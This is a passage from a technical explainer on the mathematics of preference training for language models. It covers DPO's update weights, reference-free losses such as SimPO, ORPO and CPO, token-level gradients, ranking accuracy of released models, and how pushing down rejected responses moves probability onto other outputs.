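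Pairs keep their weight when their margins grow slowly. The model need not have ranked these pairs wrongly at first, because the reference margin drops out of the linear analysis. How quickly a margin grows depends on the pair's gradient and how it aligns with the gradients of other pairs. If a pair's label contradicts those of many similar pairs, its margin will grow little, so it may keep a high weight. Some of the most influential pairs late in training could therefore be labelling errors.

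### Training without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues also tried Unlikelihood, a method that changes the likelihoods in the same direction as DPO but without a variable weight. It raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with an optional coefficient between 0 and 1 on the lowering. They tested it on the sentiment of film reviews. On the harder task of summarizing Reddit posts, it produced meaningless text, and the two samples in the paper are mostly the word "when" repeated. They left the method out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons.

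The paper attributes this problem to the unconstrained lowering of likelihood. A log-probability has no lower limit, so this loss can keep falling as long as training makes the rejected response less likely. Because the weight is constant, training keeps lowering that response's likelihood at full strength even after it is negligible. The DPO loss has no minimum at a finite margin either, but its weight shrinks as the margin grows. At a reward margin of 5, the weight is about 1.3% of its starting value.

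Two samples are weak evidence. The test also removed the reference model along with the fading weight, because the reference model enters the DPO gradient only through that weight. Losses that keep a fading weight but have no reference model produce usable models, so the fading seems to matter more than the reference model for preventing this kind of collapse.

### Losses with no reference model

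If the reference model is removed from the DPO loss, the model's own ranking takes its place in the weight. With a scale of 1 and no adjustment for length, the loss is −log σ(log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)), and the weight is

π(y⁻ | x) / (π(y⁺ | x) + π(y⁻ | x))

A pair's weight in the update is the rejected response's share of the probability that the model gives to the two responses together. If the model gives A a probability of 0.70 and B 0.20, the weight is 0.70/0.90, or 0.78, for "B over A" and 0.22 for "A over B". The prior therefore affects the first update, and pairs that contradict the model's ranking get larger weights. DPO does not weight pairs this way, although people who misread its gradient say it does.

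The published losses add other components.

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| CPO | −log σ(β log π(y⁺) − β log π(y⁻)) − λ log π(y⁺) |
| ORPO | −log p(y⁺) − λ log σ(log [p(y⁺) / (1 − p(y⁺))] − log [p(y⁻) / (1 − p(y⁻))]) |
| SimPO | −log σ((β/T⁺) log π(y⁺) − (β/T⁻) log π(y⁻) − γ) |

The prompt x is left out to save space. T⁺ and T⁻ are the lengths of the two responses in tokens, and p(y) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities of response y, exp(log π(y) / T).

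*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), a paper on machine translation, introduced CPO. To avoid holding two models in memory, CPO approximates DPO with a uniform reference model, which makes every reference margin zero. It also adds an SFT term, with coefficient λ, to keep the model close to the preferred translations. This term pushes up the likelihood of the chosen response no matter how well the model already ranks the pair.

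*ORPO* (2024) also includes an SFT term, but compares odds, p/(1 − p), instead of probabilities. The weight of its preference term is 1 / (1 + the ratio of the chosen response's odds to the rejected response's odds). The gradient's direction also changes, because the loss divides each response's gradient by 1 − p. The formula implies that this amplifies the gradient of a response with a high likelihood, since 1/(1 − p) is close to 1 when p is small and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The paper states the opposite, that it amplifies the gradient of a response with a low likelihood.

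Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced SimPO in *SimPO*. The method has no SFT term. It uses the average log-likelihood per token, which they say is close to the quantity that guides text generation. It also subtracts a target margin γ, so a slight lead for the chosen response is not enough. They recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. *RainbowPO* (2024) places SimPO between CPO and ORPO because, like CPO, it uses no reference model and, like ORPO, it normalizes for length. *RainbowPO* also proves that ORPO's preference loss is never larger than a SimPO-like loss with no target margin and with 1/(1 − p(y⁻)) in place of β.

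Length normalization has no effect on one-token answers, so the four-answer example shows the other differences clearly. The table gives each pair's starting weight divided by the loss's coefficient (β or λ), which makes the columns comparable.

| Pair | DPO | Scale 1, no reference | ORPO | SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| A over B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
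| D over A | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.9999 |
| A over D | 0.50 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.0006 |

Length normalization is important for long responses. Suppose two 200-token responses have average log-likelihoods of −0.9 and −1.0 per token, so their total log-likelihoods differ by 20. At scale 1 without normalization, the pair's starting weight is almost exactly 1 if the chosen response is the less likely one, and 2 × 10⁻⁹ if it is the more likely one. In the second case, the model learns almost nothing from the pair. With SimPO at the settings above, the weights are 0.77 and 0.69, respectively (again divided by β). Normalization therefore brings SimPO's starting weights much closer to equal, as they are in DPO, than the one-token example suggests.

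The target margin keeps the push going after the chosen response has overtaken the rejected one. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) points out that the push persists until the chosen response leads by γ/β, and argues that this drives the model towards extreme confidence whether or not the chosen response is factually grounded. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the required lead is 0.5 in log-probability per token, so the chosen response's tokens are on average about 1.65 times as probable as the rejected response's. At that lead the weight is still β/2, which is half its maximum, as at the start of DPO, and it declines gradually as the lead grows.

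Weighting pairs by the model's current ranking gives the prior an immediate role, but does not by itself improve results. The three reference-free methods, SimPO, ORPO and CPO, all do this, yet only SimPO beat DPO when Meng and colleagues compared their length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had only been through SFT on public data, SimPO scored 21.5, DPO 15.1, ORPO 14.7 and CPO 9.8. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, SimPO scored 32.1, DPO 26.8, ORPO 24.5 and CPO 23.8. The researchers found length normalization crucial, since training without it favored longer but worse responses.

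### Reinforcement learning weights responses by sampling them

In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a response before it can learn from it. For each sampled response, the basic update is an advantage, which measures how much better the response scored than expected, multiplied by ∇ log π(y | x). Averaged over many samples, the contribution of response y is

π(y | x) × advantage × ∇ log π(y | x)

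The prior likelihood multiplies the whole term. In a hundred draws, the model samples D, which has a probability of 0.01, about once and A about seventy times.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that D is the only correct answer in the example, with a reward of 1, and that each group has eight responses. D is absent from 92% of groups, and because all rewards in those groups are equal, they provide no information about which answer is better. When D appears once, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the seven wrong answers gets −0.38, so the rare success has a strong effect.

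A DPO pair that prefers D to A has its full starting weight of β/2 when training reaches it, even if the model would practically never write D, as with the 200-token response from earlier, whose likelihood was 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Preference pairs can therefore move a model towards text that it would not produce during reinforcement learning. However, training on very unlikely responses has side effects on other responses, which a later section describes.

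### The pull of a single token

The update weight applies to a whole response, but the response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, and these differ greatly in size. Before a model assigns probabilities to the next token, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. For token k,

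log π(k) = z_k − log Σ exp(z_j)

Differentiating with respect to the logits gives

gradient of log π(k) = (one-hot vector for k) − (the model's probabilities)

The one-hot vector has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. The difference between it and the model's probability vector is small if the model already gave the token a probability near 1, and large if the model gave it a low probability.

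| Token | Probability | Gradient on the logits of A, B, C, D | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | (0.30, −0.20, −0.09, −0.01) | 0.37 |
| B | 0.20 | (−0.70, 0.80, −0.09, −0.01) | 1.07 |
| C | 0.09 | (−0.70, −0.20, 0.91, −0.01) | 1.17 |
| D | 0.01 | (−0.70, −0.20, −0.09, 0.99) | 1.23 |

The gradient with respect to the logits is more than three times as long for D as for A. Its length cannot exceed √2, or about 1.41, so a token with a probability of one in a million has a gradient only slightly longer than D's.

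Ren and Sutherland show that DPO multiplies each token's gradient by the pair's update weight, with a plus sign for the chosen response and a minus sign for the rejected one. If two responses begin with the same ten words, the gradients from those words are identical and cancel in the DPO update. (In SimPO they cancel only if the responses are equally long, because SimPO divides each response's contribution by its length.) At the first token where the responses differ, the context is still the same, so the model's probabilities cancel, leaving the one-hot vector of the chosen token minus that of the rejected token. The length of this difference is √2 whatever the prior probabilities were. In the four-answer example, the gradient on the logits in the first DPO update is therefore the same size for every pair.

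Once the responses diverge, their contexts differ and their gradients no longer cancel, so more surprising tokens have a larger effect on the update. The cancellation before that point seems to matter in practice. When Sasaki and Sato computed the gradient of a representative pair in each of five models, more than 90% of its entries were close to zero, compared with 4% to 20% for SFT on the chosen response alone. They attribute the difference to tokens that the two responses share.

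### Should surprising tokens dominate?

Most measurements of how token probability affects a whole update come from reinforcement learning. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved that the size of a token's gradient at every layer lies between two bounds proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. The proof assumes that each layer stretches or shrinks gradients by a limited factor. The bounds can be far apart over many layers, but in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO on logic puzzles, the size of the gradient over all the parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − π.

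Researchers updated a model using only tokens with a probability below 0.25, and the resulting changes closely resembled those from a normal update. High-probability tokens changed more than they did in an update on high-probability tokens alone. Because of this interference from low-probability tokens, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with a probability above 0.75 in better-than-average responses gained probability, although the update was supposed to raise all of them.

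*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. The gradient from tokens with a probability below 0.2 was 409% as long as the full gradient, compared with 50% for tokens above 0.8. One group's gradient can be longer than the full gradient because the paper isolates each group, while in the full gradient the contributions of different tokens partly cancel. For tokens chosen for high entropy, meaning that the model was unsure what should come next, the figure was 340%. The paper suggests that high-entropy tokens are a safer choice because they are informative but come from flatter distributions, which change more stably.

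Yang and colleagues tried two ways to limit the influence of improbable tokens. The simpler one multiplies each token's advantage by απ + (1 − α), where π is the token's probability. With α at 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.1 keeps 55% of its advantage and one with a probability of 0.9 keeps 95%. The other method updates the model on low-probability tokens first and then on high-probability ones, so that the second update can correct interference from the first. With a 3-billion-parameter model on the logic puzzles, the first method improved on ordinary GRPO by 35.9%, the second by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%.

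Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about preference training in *ConfPO*. They used SimPO to train models on only the tokens with relatively high probability under the model and, separately, on only those with relatively low probability. In both cases, the model learned to separate chosen from rejected responses on the tokens it was trained on. But training on the high-probability tokens either didn't improve AlpacaEval 2 results or made them worse, while training on the low-probability tokens worked better than training on all tokens.

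Their method, ConfPO, turns this into a rule. For each response, it calculates the average token probability under the current model and applies the SimPO loss only to tokens at or below that average. In the number 22, which the model writes as two tokens, the rule might keep the first digit, where several options were plausible, and drop the more predictable second digit. The rule needs no extra model or computation. It kept about 40% of tokens at the start of training and 45% to 49% at the end.

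| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, all tokens | 27.1 | 27.0 |
| SimPO, random tokens | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| SimPO, ConfPO's tokens | 28.9 | 28.3 |
| DPO, all tokens | 18.1 | 25.4 |
| DPO, ConfPO's tokens | 23.3 | 29.4 |

These are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for models that started from SFT versions. They are higher than the scores from Meng and colleagues because they come from a different automatic judge. Random selection kept the same share of tokens as ConfPO but did worse than using all of them, so ConfPO's benefit does not come simply from training on fewer tokens. However, ConfPO's improvement over SimPO is small, and was only 0.3 points on the instruction-tuned Llama model. Yoon and colleagues also chose new values of β and γ for ConfPO but used the published ones for SimPO, which may explain part of the difference.

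The two lines of work can both be right, because an improbable token means something different in each. In reinforcement learning, the model samples the tokens itself and every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a rare token in a correct answer may just be a random slip. In a fixed preference pair, improbable tokens more often mark where the text differs from what the model would have written, and the label may well depend on those differences. Rare tokens are also sampled less often in reinforcement learning, which partly offsets their larger gradients, whereas a fixed dataset repeats the same improbable tokens in every epoch. None of these studies tested both approaches on the same model and data, so this explanation is a conjecture.

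## Why training seldom reverses the model's initial ranking

At the start of DPO every pair has the same update weight, but some pairs need a much larger change in the two responses' relative likelihood than others. If the reference model gave the rejected response a higher likelihood, training has to close that gap before the chosen response becomes more likely. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) worked out how low the loss must fall for this reversal to happen, and found that it was uncommon in their experiments.

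### The ranking threshold

A model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the chosen response at least the probability of the rejected one. Chen and colleagues proved that this happens exactly when

DPO loss of the pair ≤ −log σ(−β × reference margin)

To prove this, let Δ be the trained model's log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x), so that the loss is −log σ(β × (Δ − reference margin)). Since β and the reference margin are constants, the loss depends only on Δ and falls whenever Δ rises. The ranking is correct when Δ is zero or more. Setting Δ to zero gives the loss on the right-hand side above, so a lower loss means Δ is positive and a higher loss means it is negative.

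Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. The table gives the loss at which a pair's ranking reverses and how much of its starting update weight remains then.

| Reference margin | Loss needed, β = 0.1 | Weight left, β = 0.1 | Loss needed, β = 0.01 | Weight left, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.25 | 0.633 | 94% | 0.687 | 99% |
| −10 | 0.313 | 54% | 0.644 | 95% |
| −50 | 0.0067 | 1.3% | 0.474 | 76% |
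| −100 | 0.00005 | 0.009% | 0.313 | 54% |

The first row is the pair "B over A" from the four-answer example. The partial training described earlier lowered its loss to 0.643, slightly above the 0.633 needed to reverse the ranking.

A pair with a reference margin of −50 needs its log-likelihood gap to grow by 50 before the two responses are equally likely, whatever the value of β. But β affects how quickly the update shrinks as the gap grows. At β = 0.1, the update has almost vanished by the time the responses are equally likely. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. The update shrinks because the model has improved on the reference, even though it still gives the rejected response more probability.

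The loss threshold for a correct ranking is higher for pairs that started in the right order. With a reference margin of +10 and β at 0.1, the ranking stays correct until the loss exceeds 1.31, so the model can get considerably worse on the pair and still rank it correctly. The average loss over a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how many pairs the model ranks correctly.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, can leave a pair in the wrong order even after perfect training. It replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, which is smallest when the log-likelihood gap between the preferred and rejected responses has grown by 1/(2τ), where τ is a coefficient developers choose. If τ is 0.1, the target growth is 5, so a pair whose gap under the reference model is below −5 is still in the wrong order when its loss is zero.

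### Rankings in released models

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of 14 openly available models on 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets. For two of the models, Tülu 2 and Zephyr, they had versions from before and after DPO. The table shows accuracy on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, and on AlpacaFarm, in which several people rated each pair. "Total" compares the log-likelihoods of whole responses, and "per token" first divides them by length.

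| Model | HH-RLHF, total | HH-RLHF, per token | AlpacaFarm, total | AlpacaFarm, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B, before DPO | 46.7% | 51.8% | 41.9% | 53.2% |
| Tülu 2 7B, after DPO | 46.1% | 51.4% | 42.1% | 53.4% |
| Zephyr 7B, before DPO | 46.2% | 49.5% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, after DPO | 46.5% | 50.9% | 42.1% | 54.3% |

DPO changed none of these figures by more than 1.4 percentage points. Zephyr's developers had trained it on pairs from UltraFeedback instead, but it ranked responses poorly on that dataset too. Chen and colleagues counted an UltraFeedback example as correct only if the model put four responses in exactly the right order, which random guessing would achieve 4.2% of the time. Zephyr scored 1.5% before DPO and 1.8% after, or 2.7% and 3.5% when responses were ranked by likelihood per token.

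Llama 2 Chat and the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B also stayed below 60% on almost every dataset. The main exception was the synthetic dataset Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, on which Llama 2 Chat reached 75.4% in total and 94.5% per token. The base version of Llama 2, which had no preference training, scored 77.9% and 93.6%, so the high accuracy evidently came from easy pairs rather than preference training.

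The posterior formula keeps some of the prior's influence, but a perfectly trained model would still rank many more pairs correctly than the actual models did. Chen and colleagues applied the posterior-odds formula to the AlpacaFarm pairs, using the raters' votes, to calculate this ideal accuracy at five values of β from 0.01 to 10. The median was 99% for Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Llama 2 Chat and 93% for Gemma, while the models' actual accuracy on total log-likelihood was 40% to 42%. Including the per-token comparison, the difference between ideal and actual accuracy, called the "alignment gap", ranged from 19 to 59 points.

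The measured accuracies are low regardless of the ideal calculation, but the gap between them and the ideal accuracies is probably overstated. The perfectly trained model in the calculation has learned from the votes on these very pairs, whereas the real models had to generalize from other data. The ideal figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. A β of 10 raises the raters' odds to the power 0.1. Chen and colleagues counted a unanimous vote as odds of about 1,000 to 1, which become 2 to 1. Those odds can reverse the reference model's ranking only if it favors the wrong response by less than 0.69 in log-likelihood. Yet the lowest ideal accuracy for Zephyr on total log-likelihood, which should be the one for β = 10, is 90%. Zephyr ranked only 41.5% of pairs correctly before DPO, so to reach 90%, about five in six of its wrongly ranked pairs would need log-likelihoods within 0.69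 of each other, and whole responses are rarely that close.

### Following individual pairs through training

Comparing released models cannot show whether a model failed to learn its training pairs or learned them but failed to generalize. Chen and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B themselves on HH-RLHF, three times each, using SFT and then DPO. For 1,000 of the training pairs, they recorded at each stage whether the reference model had ranked the pair correctly and whether the current model did.

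In the Pythia run that the paper describes in most detail, the DPO loss fell steadily both on pairs that the model ranked correctly at the start and on pairs that it kept ranking incorrectly. But when validation loss was lowest, training had reversed fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings. The model reversed many more only later, when it was already overfitting. Most GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss at the end of the first of five passes through the data. Llama 2 was trained for only one pass.

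Some pairs have extreme reference margins. In one, a user has been asking about VPN services and says they will check a review site. The chosen response is a paragraph of more than 100 words about comparing services, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference margin is −457.6. With β at 0.1, the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ for the paragraph to become the more likely reply. After training, the average loss over three runs was 3.05, well above the starting value, so training on the other pairs had made the model favor the rejected reply even more strongly.

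A small reference margin did not guarantee a correct ranking after training either. For three pairs with margins between −0.26 and −0.45, the average losses after training were 0.86, 0.19 and 0.16. The first pair needed only a small change to reach the right order, but it moved the other way. The threshold gives how far a pair must move to be ranked correctly, but whether training moves it that far also depends on the other pairs, because they all share the same parameters.

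*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) isolates this second cause in a model with a single parameter, θ. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the model gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. When 50 of 60 comparisons were between the first and third responses, DPO raised θ to 0.40. The probabilities became 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, so the second response, which is the best, ranked last. With ten comparisons of each pair, θ fell to −0.43 and the second response ranked first, with a probability of 0.48. The example shows that the prior is not the only obstacle to a correct ranking, though this effect may be much weaker in large language models, which are far more flexible.

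Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they trained on only one dataset, but they expect the findings to hold for other data because the threshold does. They also note that their theory covers behavior on the training pairs, does not describe the optimization process, and cannot rigorously predict what text a model will generate.

The choice of β matters more than their conclusion suggests. They write that even mild errors in the reference model can make it "virtually impossible" for DPO to correct a ranking. But ranking accuracy rose steadily as Liu, Liu and Cohan lowered β, so a low β can reverse many rankings. Quality fell at the lowest values, however, so it is unclear whether reversing these rankings makes the model better.

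### Ranking accuracy, reward accuracy and win rate

Developers who use DPO often monitor reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive reward margin. A positive margin means that the chosen response has become more likely relative to the rejected one since training began, so reward accuracy can be high while ranking accuracy is low. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs where DPO's implicit reward favored the chosen response, that response still had the lower log-likelihood per token.

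Win rate is the share of a model's generated responses that a judge prefers to an opponent's. Chen and colleagues measured it during DPO training of Pythia 2.8B, with GPT-4 as the judge, the reference model as the opponent, and 500 responses to training prompts. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but as the model's parameters moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate declined. The loss on both training and test data was still falling at that point, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense.

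They then varied the reference model's influence directly by multiplying the reference margin by a factor s:

loss = −log σ(β × (Δ − s × reference margin))

The factor s multiplies the reference model's margin, so s = 1 gives ordinary DPO. At s = 0 the reference model drops out, and the loss must fall below 0.693 for any pair to be ranked correctly. At s = 2 the reference margin doubles, which makes wrong rankings harder to reverse. Pythia 2.8B was trained at nine values of s, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and the best model was taken for each. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose or fell together as s changed for values of 1.25 and above, but not for lower values. Across these models too, the two measures moved in opposite directions once the parameters were far from their starting point.

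Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the reward margin too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. The evidence for the split comes from a single small model, and with 500 comparisons, chance can move a win rate by about two points. Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern with SimPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. SimPO's reward is the average log-likelihood per token, so its reward accuracy is the same as per-token ranking accuracy. Raising the target margin increased this accuracy on held-out pairs, but the AlpacaEval 2 score rose and then fell.

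### Does a wrong ranking matter?

Chen and colleagues say they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality, and two of them, Zhang and Ranganath, later explained why it fails. In *Preference learning made easy* (2025), they set two conditions for any score based on preference data. First, if a model and its opponent each always give one fixed response, a model whose response raters prefer more often must score higher. Second, if a model behaves like one model some of the time and like another the rest of the time, its score must be the average of their scores, weighted by how often it behaves like each. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents. The second condition makes the score an average over responses, weighted by how often they occur, and the first determines what to average. They proved that only a win rate, or a version of it that rescales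 the preference probabilities, meets both conditions.

Ranking accuracy violates the second condition because it counts every pair equally, including pairs of responses that the model would almost never write. It also ignores the size of a change. Suppose B is the better answer in the four-answer example, and training lowers A's probability from 0.70 to 0.46 and raises B's from 0.20 to 0.44. The model now gives B more than twice as often, but its ranking accuracy on the pair is still zero because A is still more likely.

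Chosen responses are usually longer than rejected ones, which lowers their total log-likelihood and helps explain why many of the ranking accuracies are below 50%. In the VPN example, a model ranks the pair correctly only if it gives one particular paragraph a higher probability than a two-word stock phrase. A model could answer with a helpful paragraph almost every time and still fail this test, because the probability is spread over so many possible paragraphs.

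Dividing by length does not fully solve the problem. Chen and colleagues point out that models do not sample from length-normalized likelihoods, so the adjusted ranking may have little to do with what a model writes. The adjustment can also introduce the opposite bias, toward longer responses. Meng and colleagues found that longer responses tended to have a higher log-likelihood per token, with a rank correlation of 0.34 for a model trained with SimPO and 0.59 for one trained with DPO. This bias would favor chosen responses even if the model had learned nothing about quality, yet per-token accuracy on HH-RLHF was only about 50%.

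A third objection is that it can be correct for the model to keep ranking the rejected response above the chosen one. With a reference margin of −50 and β at 0.1, the chosen response should overtake the rejected one only if more than 99.3% of raters prefer it, according to the posterior-odds formula. Most datasets record a single label per pair, which cannot establish that level of agreement. If the label is wrong, reversing the ranking would do harm.

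These objections undermine the idea that a model with 45% ranking accuracy has failed to learn what people prefer, but not the narrower finding that DPO mostly preserves the order of likelihoods. That finding matters when likelihoods directly determine the outcome, for example when a prompt has a few short answers of equal length and the model gives the most likely one.

### Evidence from newer models

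No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment of tracking individual pairs on newer models. In the closest work, Yuan and colleagues applied DPO to a Llama 3 8B model for one pass through UltraFeedback, with β at 0.01. Afterward, the model ranked 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly.

They also tested whether the reference margin was holding accuracy down by replacing every negative reference margin with zero and leaving everything else unchanged, a method they call HyPO. Ranking accuracy rose from 55.9% to 60.4%, and the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.3 to 28.8. This supports the threshold explanation, since the loss changed only for pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. But 39.6% of pairs were still ranked wrongly, so most of the original errors had some other cause. Replacing the negative margins might have a larger effect at β = 0.1,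 where the update weight fades much sooner.

A better reference model does not remove the problem. Yuan and colleagues scored the UltraFeedback training pairs with a Llama 3 8B model already trained with SimPO, and the rejected response still had the higher total log-likelihood in about 45% of pairs. They warn that their method could amplify label noise, because it trains most strongly on pairs that the reference model ranks opposite to the label, and the model's ranking is sometimes correct.

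Recent gains in ranking accuracy from DPO are also modest. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, use ranking accuracy on held-out pairs to measure alignment. Training on different subsets of their data, grouped by features such as the reference margin, raised accuracy by 2.3 to 4.0 points. These are net changes, so the total number of pairs whose ranking reversed, in either direction, could be larger.

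In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite practical conclusion to Chen and colleagues. They argued that because DPO rarely corrects wrongly ranked pairs, it should give them less weight. They multiplied the loss by a factor that shrinks when the reward margin is negative. With this change, a Llama 3 8B model's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 was 54.7, compared with 48.2 for DPO. A version that gave more weight to the wrongly ranked pairs did worse than DPO.

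The FocalPO result does not contradict the HyPO result, because the two methods define a wrong ranking differently. FocalPO reduces the weight of pairs with a negative reward margin, on which the model has got worse since training began, and these may include many bad labels. HyPO increases the weight of pairs with a negative reference margin, many of which the model is learning successfully. The two versions of FocalPO that were tested also differed in how strongly they reweighted the loss. At a reward margin of zero, the factor that emphasized wrongly ranked pairs halved the loss, while the factor that de-emphasized them reduced it by only about 3%. This may explain part of the difference in their results.

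## Where probability goes when a response is pushed down

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses. The gap grows when the chosen response gains probability, or when both lose probability and the rejected one loses more. If both log-likelihoods fall by 10, the loss stays the same. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, so whatever the pair loses goes to responses that no labeller compared.

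Pushing down an already unlikely response can cause the squeezing effect, in which probability moves to the model's most likely output and away from most others. Likelihood displacement is a different effect, in which the chosen response loses probability even though the preference loss falls. Squeezing comes from the push on the rejected response alone, while displacement depends on how the pushes on both responses combine, and each can occur without the other. Researchers often treat the two as one phenomenon. For example, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* uses the phrase "squeezing effect (also known as likelihood displacement)" in its abstract.

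### Pushing down a single answer

In the four-answer example, the gradient of D's log-probability with respect to the logits is (−0.70, −0.20, −0.09, 0.99). Training pushes D down by moving the logits in the opposite direction, so a step of size one adds 0.70 to A's logit, 0.20 to B's and 0.09 to C's, and subtracts 0.99 from D's. The table shows the resulting probabilities, and those from pushing down B or A instead.

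| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down B | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.877 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

D had little probability to lose, and it lost only 0.008. A still gained 0.103, nearly all of it from B and C, although the update contained no information about either. Pushing down A raises the probability of all the other answers, as most people would expect.

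Ren (2025) gives an intuitive explanation in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. Softmax divides each logit's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials, so training can make D less likely by lowering D's logit or by increasing that sum. The exponential rises fastest where it is already large, so raising the top logit increases the sum most. The gradient both lowers D's logit and raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities.

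For a small step, the outcome follows a simple rule. When training pushes down answer y, another answer i gains probability exactly when

π(i) > S − π(y), where S = Σ π(j)², summed over all answers j

S, which is 0.538 here, is the chance that two answers sampled from the model are the same, so it measures how concentrated the model's probability is. If training pushes down D, an answer needs a probability above 0.528 to gain, and only A is above that. If training pushes down A, the threshold is negative and every other answer gains. A model that spreads its probability evenly has a threshold of zero, whichever answer training pushes down. The threshold is highest when the model's probability is concentrated and the rejected answer is very unlikely, as often happens when a pretrained model learns from responses written by someone else.

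Ren and Sutherland proved two parts of this for a softmax classifier with fixed features. The class that training pushes down always loses probability, and the most likely of the remaining classes always gains. They describe the rest as trends and illustrate them with a simulated classifier of 50 classes. Pushing down a class with a probability of about 10⁻⁵ raised the top class and lowered all the others, including three that had been fairly likely. When they pushed down the top class instead, those three rose and the rest barely changed.

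One trend they list, that the top output gains more when the rejected output is less likely, does not always hold. In the four-answer example, A gains more from a push on B than from a push on D, because B has twenty times as much probability to give up. The damage to bystanders does follow their description, since C ends up lower after the push on D than after the push on B.

Reinforcement learning also pushes responses down. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that when GRPO penalizes a token, the logits of the alternatives rise in proportion to their current probabilities, and *SPS* (2026) links this to the loss of variety during this training. The harshest case, penalizing a very unlikely response, is rare in reinforcement learning because the model seldom samples such responses. This is one argument for using on-policy pairs in preference training too.

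Whether squeezing does harm depends on whether the model's most likely output is correct. If A is the right answer, pushing down D helps. If C is right, the same update lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.09 to 0.056, even though D was wrong. *ExPO* (2025) similarly concludes that training that just pushes down wrong answers works only if the model already gives correct outputs a high probability.

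### How an update spreads to other responses

In the four-answer example, every answer has its own logit and there is only one prompt. A language model computes all its logits from shared parameters, so training on one response also changes others. Ren and Sutherland split this influence into three factors. After one small update on a training response, the change in the log-probability of any other response is approximately

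−η × 𝒜 × K × G

where η is the learning rate. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits of the training response, which sets the direction and strength of the update. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the logits of the two responses depend on the parameters. If K is large, learning one response has a strong effect on the other. 𝒜 converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability, allowing for the fact that probabilities must add up to one.

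For DPO there are two influences to combine:

−η × 𝒜 × (K⁺G⁺ − K⁻G⁻)

The plus signs refer to the chosen response and the minus signs to the rejected one, and both G terms include the pair's update weight. Another response therefore gets some of the upward push if it resembles the chosen one and some of the downward push if it resembles the rejected one. To follow these influences over many updates, the analysis assumes that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training.

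Ren and Sutherland tested the account on six models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they built a probing set of other responses, such as ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen and rejected responses, good answers to different prompts, unrelated English sentences and random strings of words. They recorded the log-likelihood of each type of response every 25 updates.

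During SFT, the chosen responses steadily gained probability. Their rephrasings gained at first and then declined, because training on the chosen responses raised them less as the model learned those responses, while the total probability stayed fixed. Random strings of words declined from the start. Answers to other training prompts kept gaining probability even when paired with the wrong prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases it learned for another.

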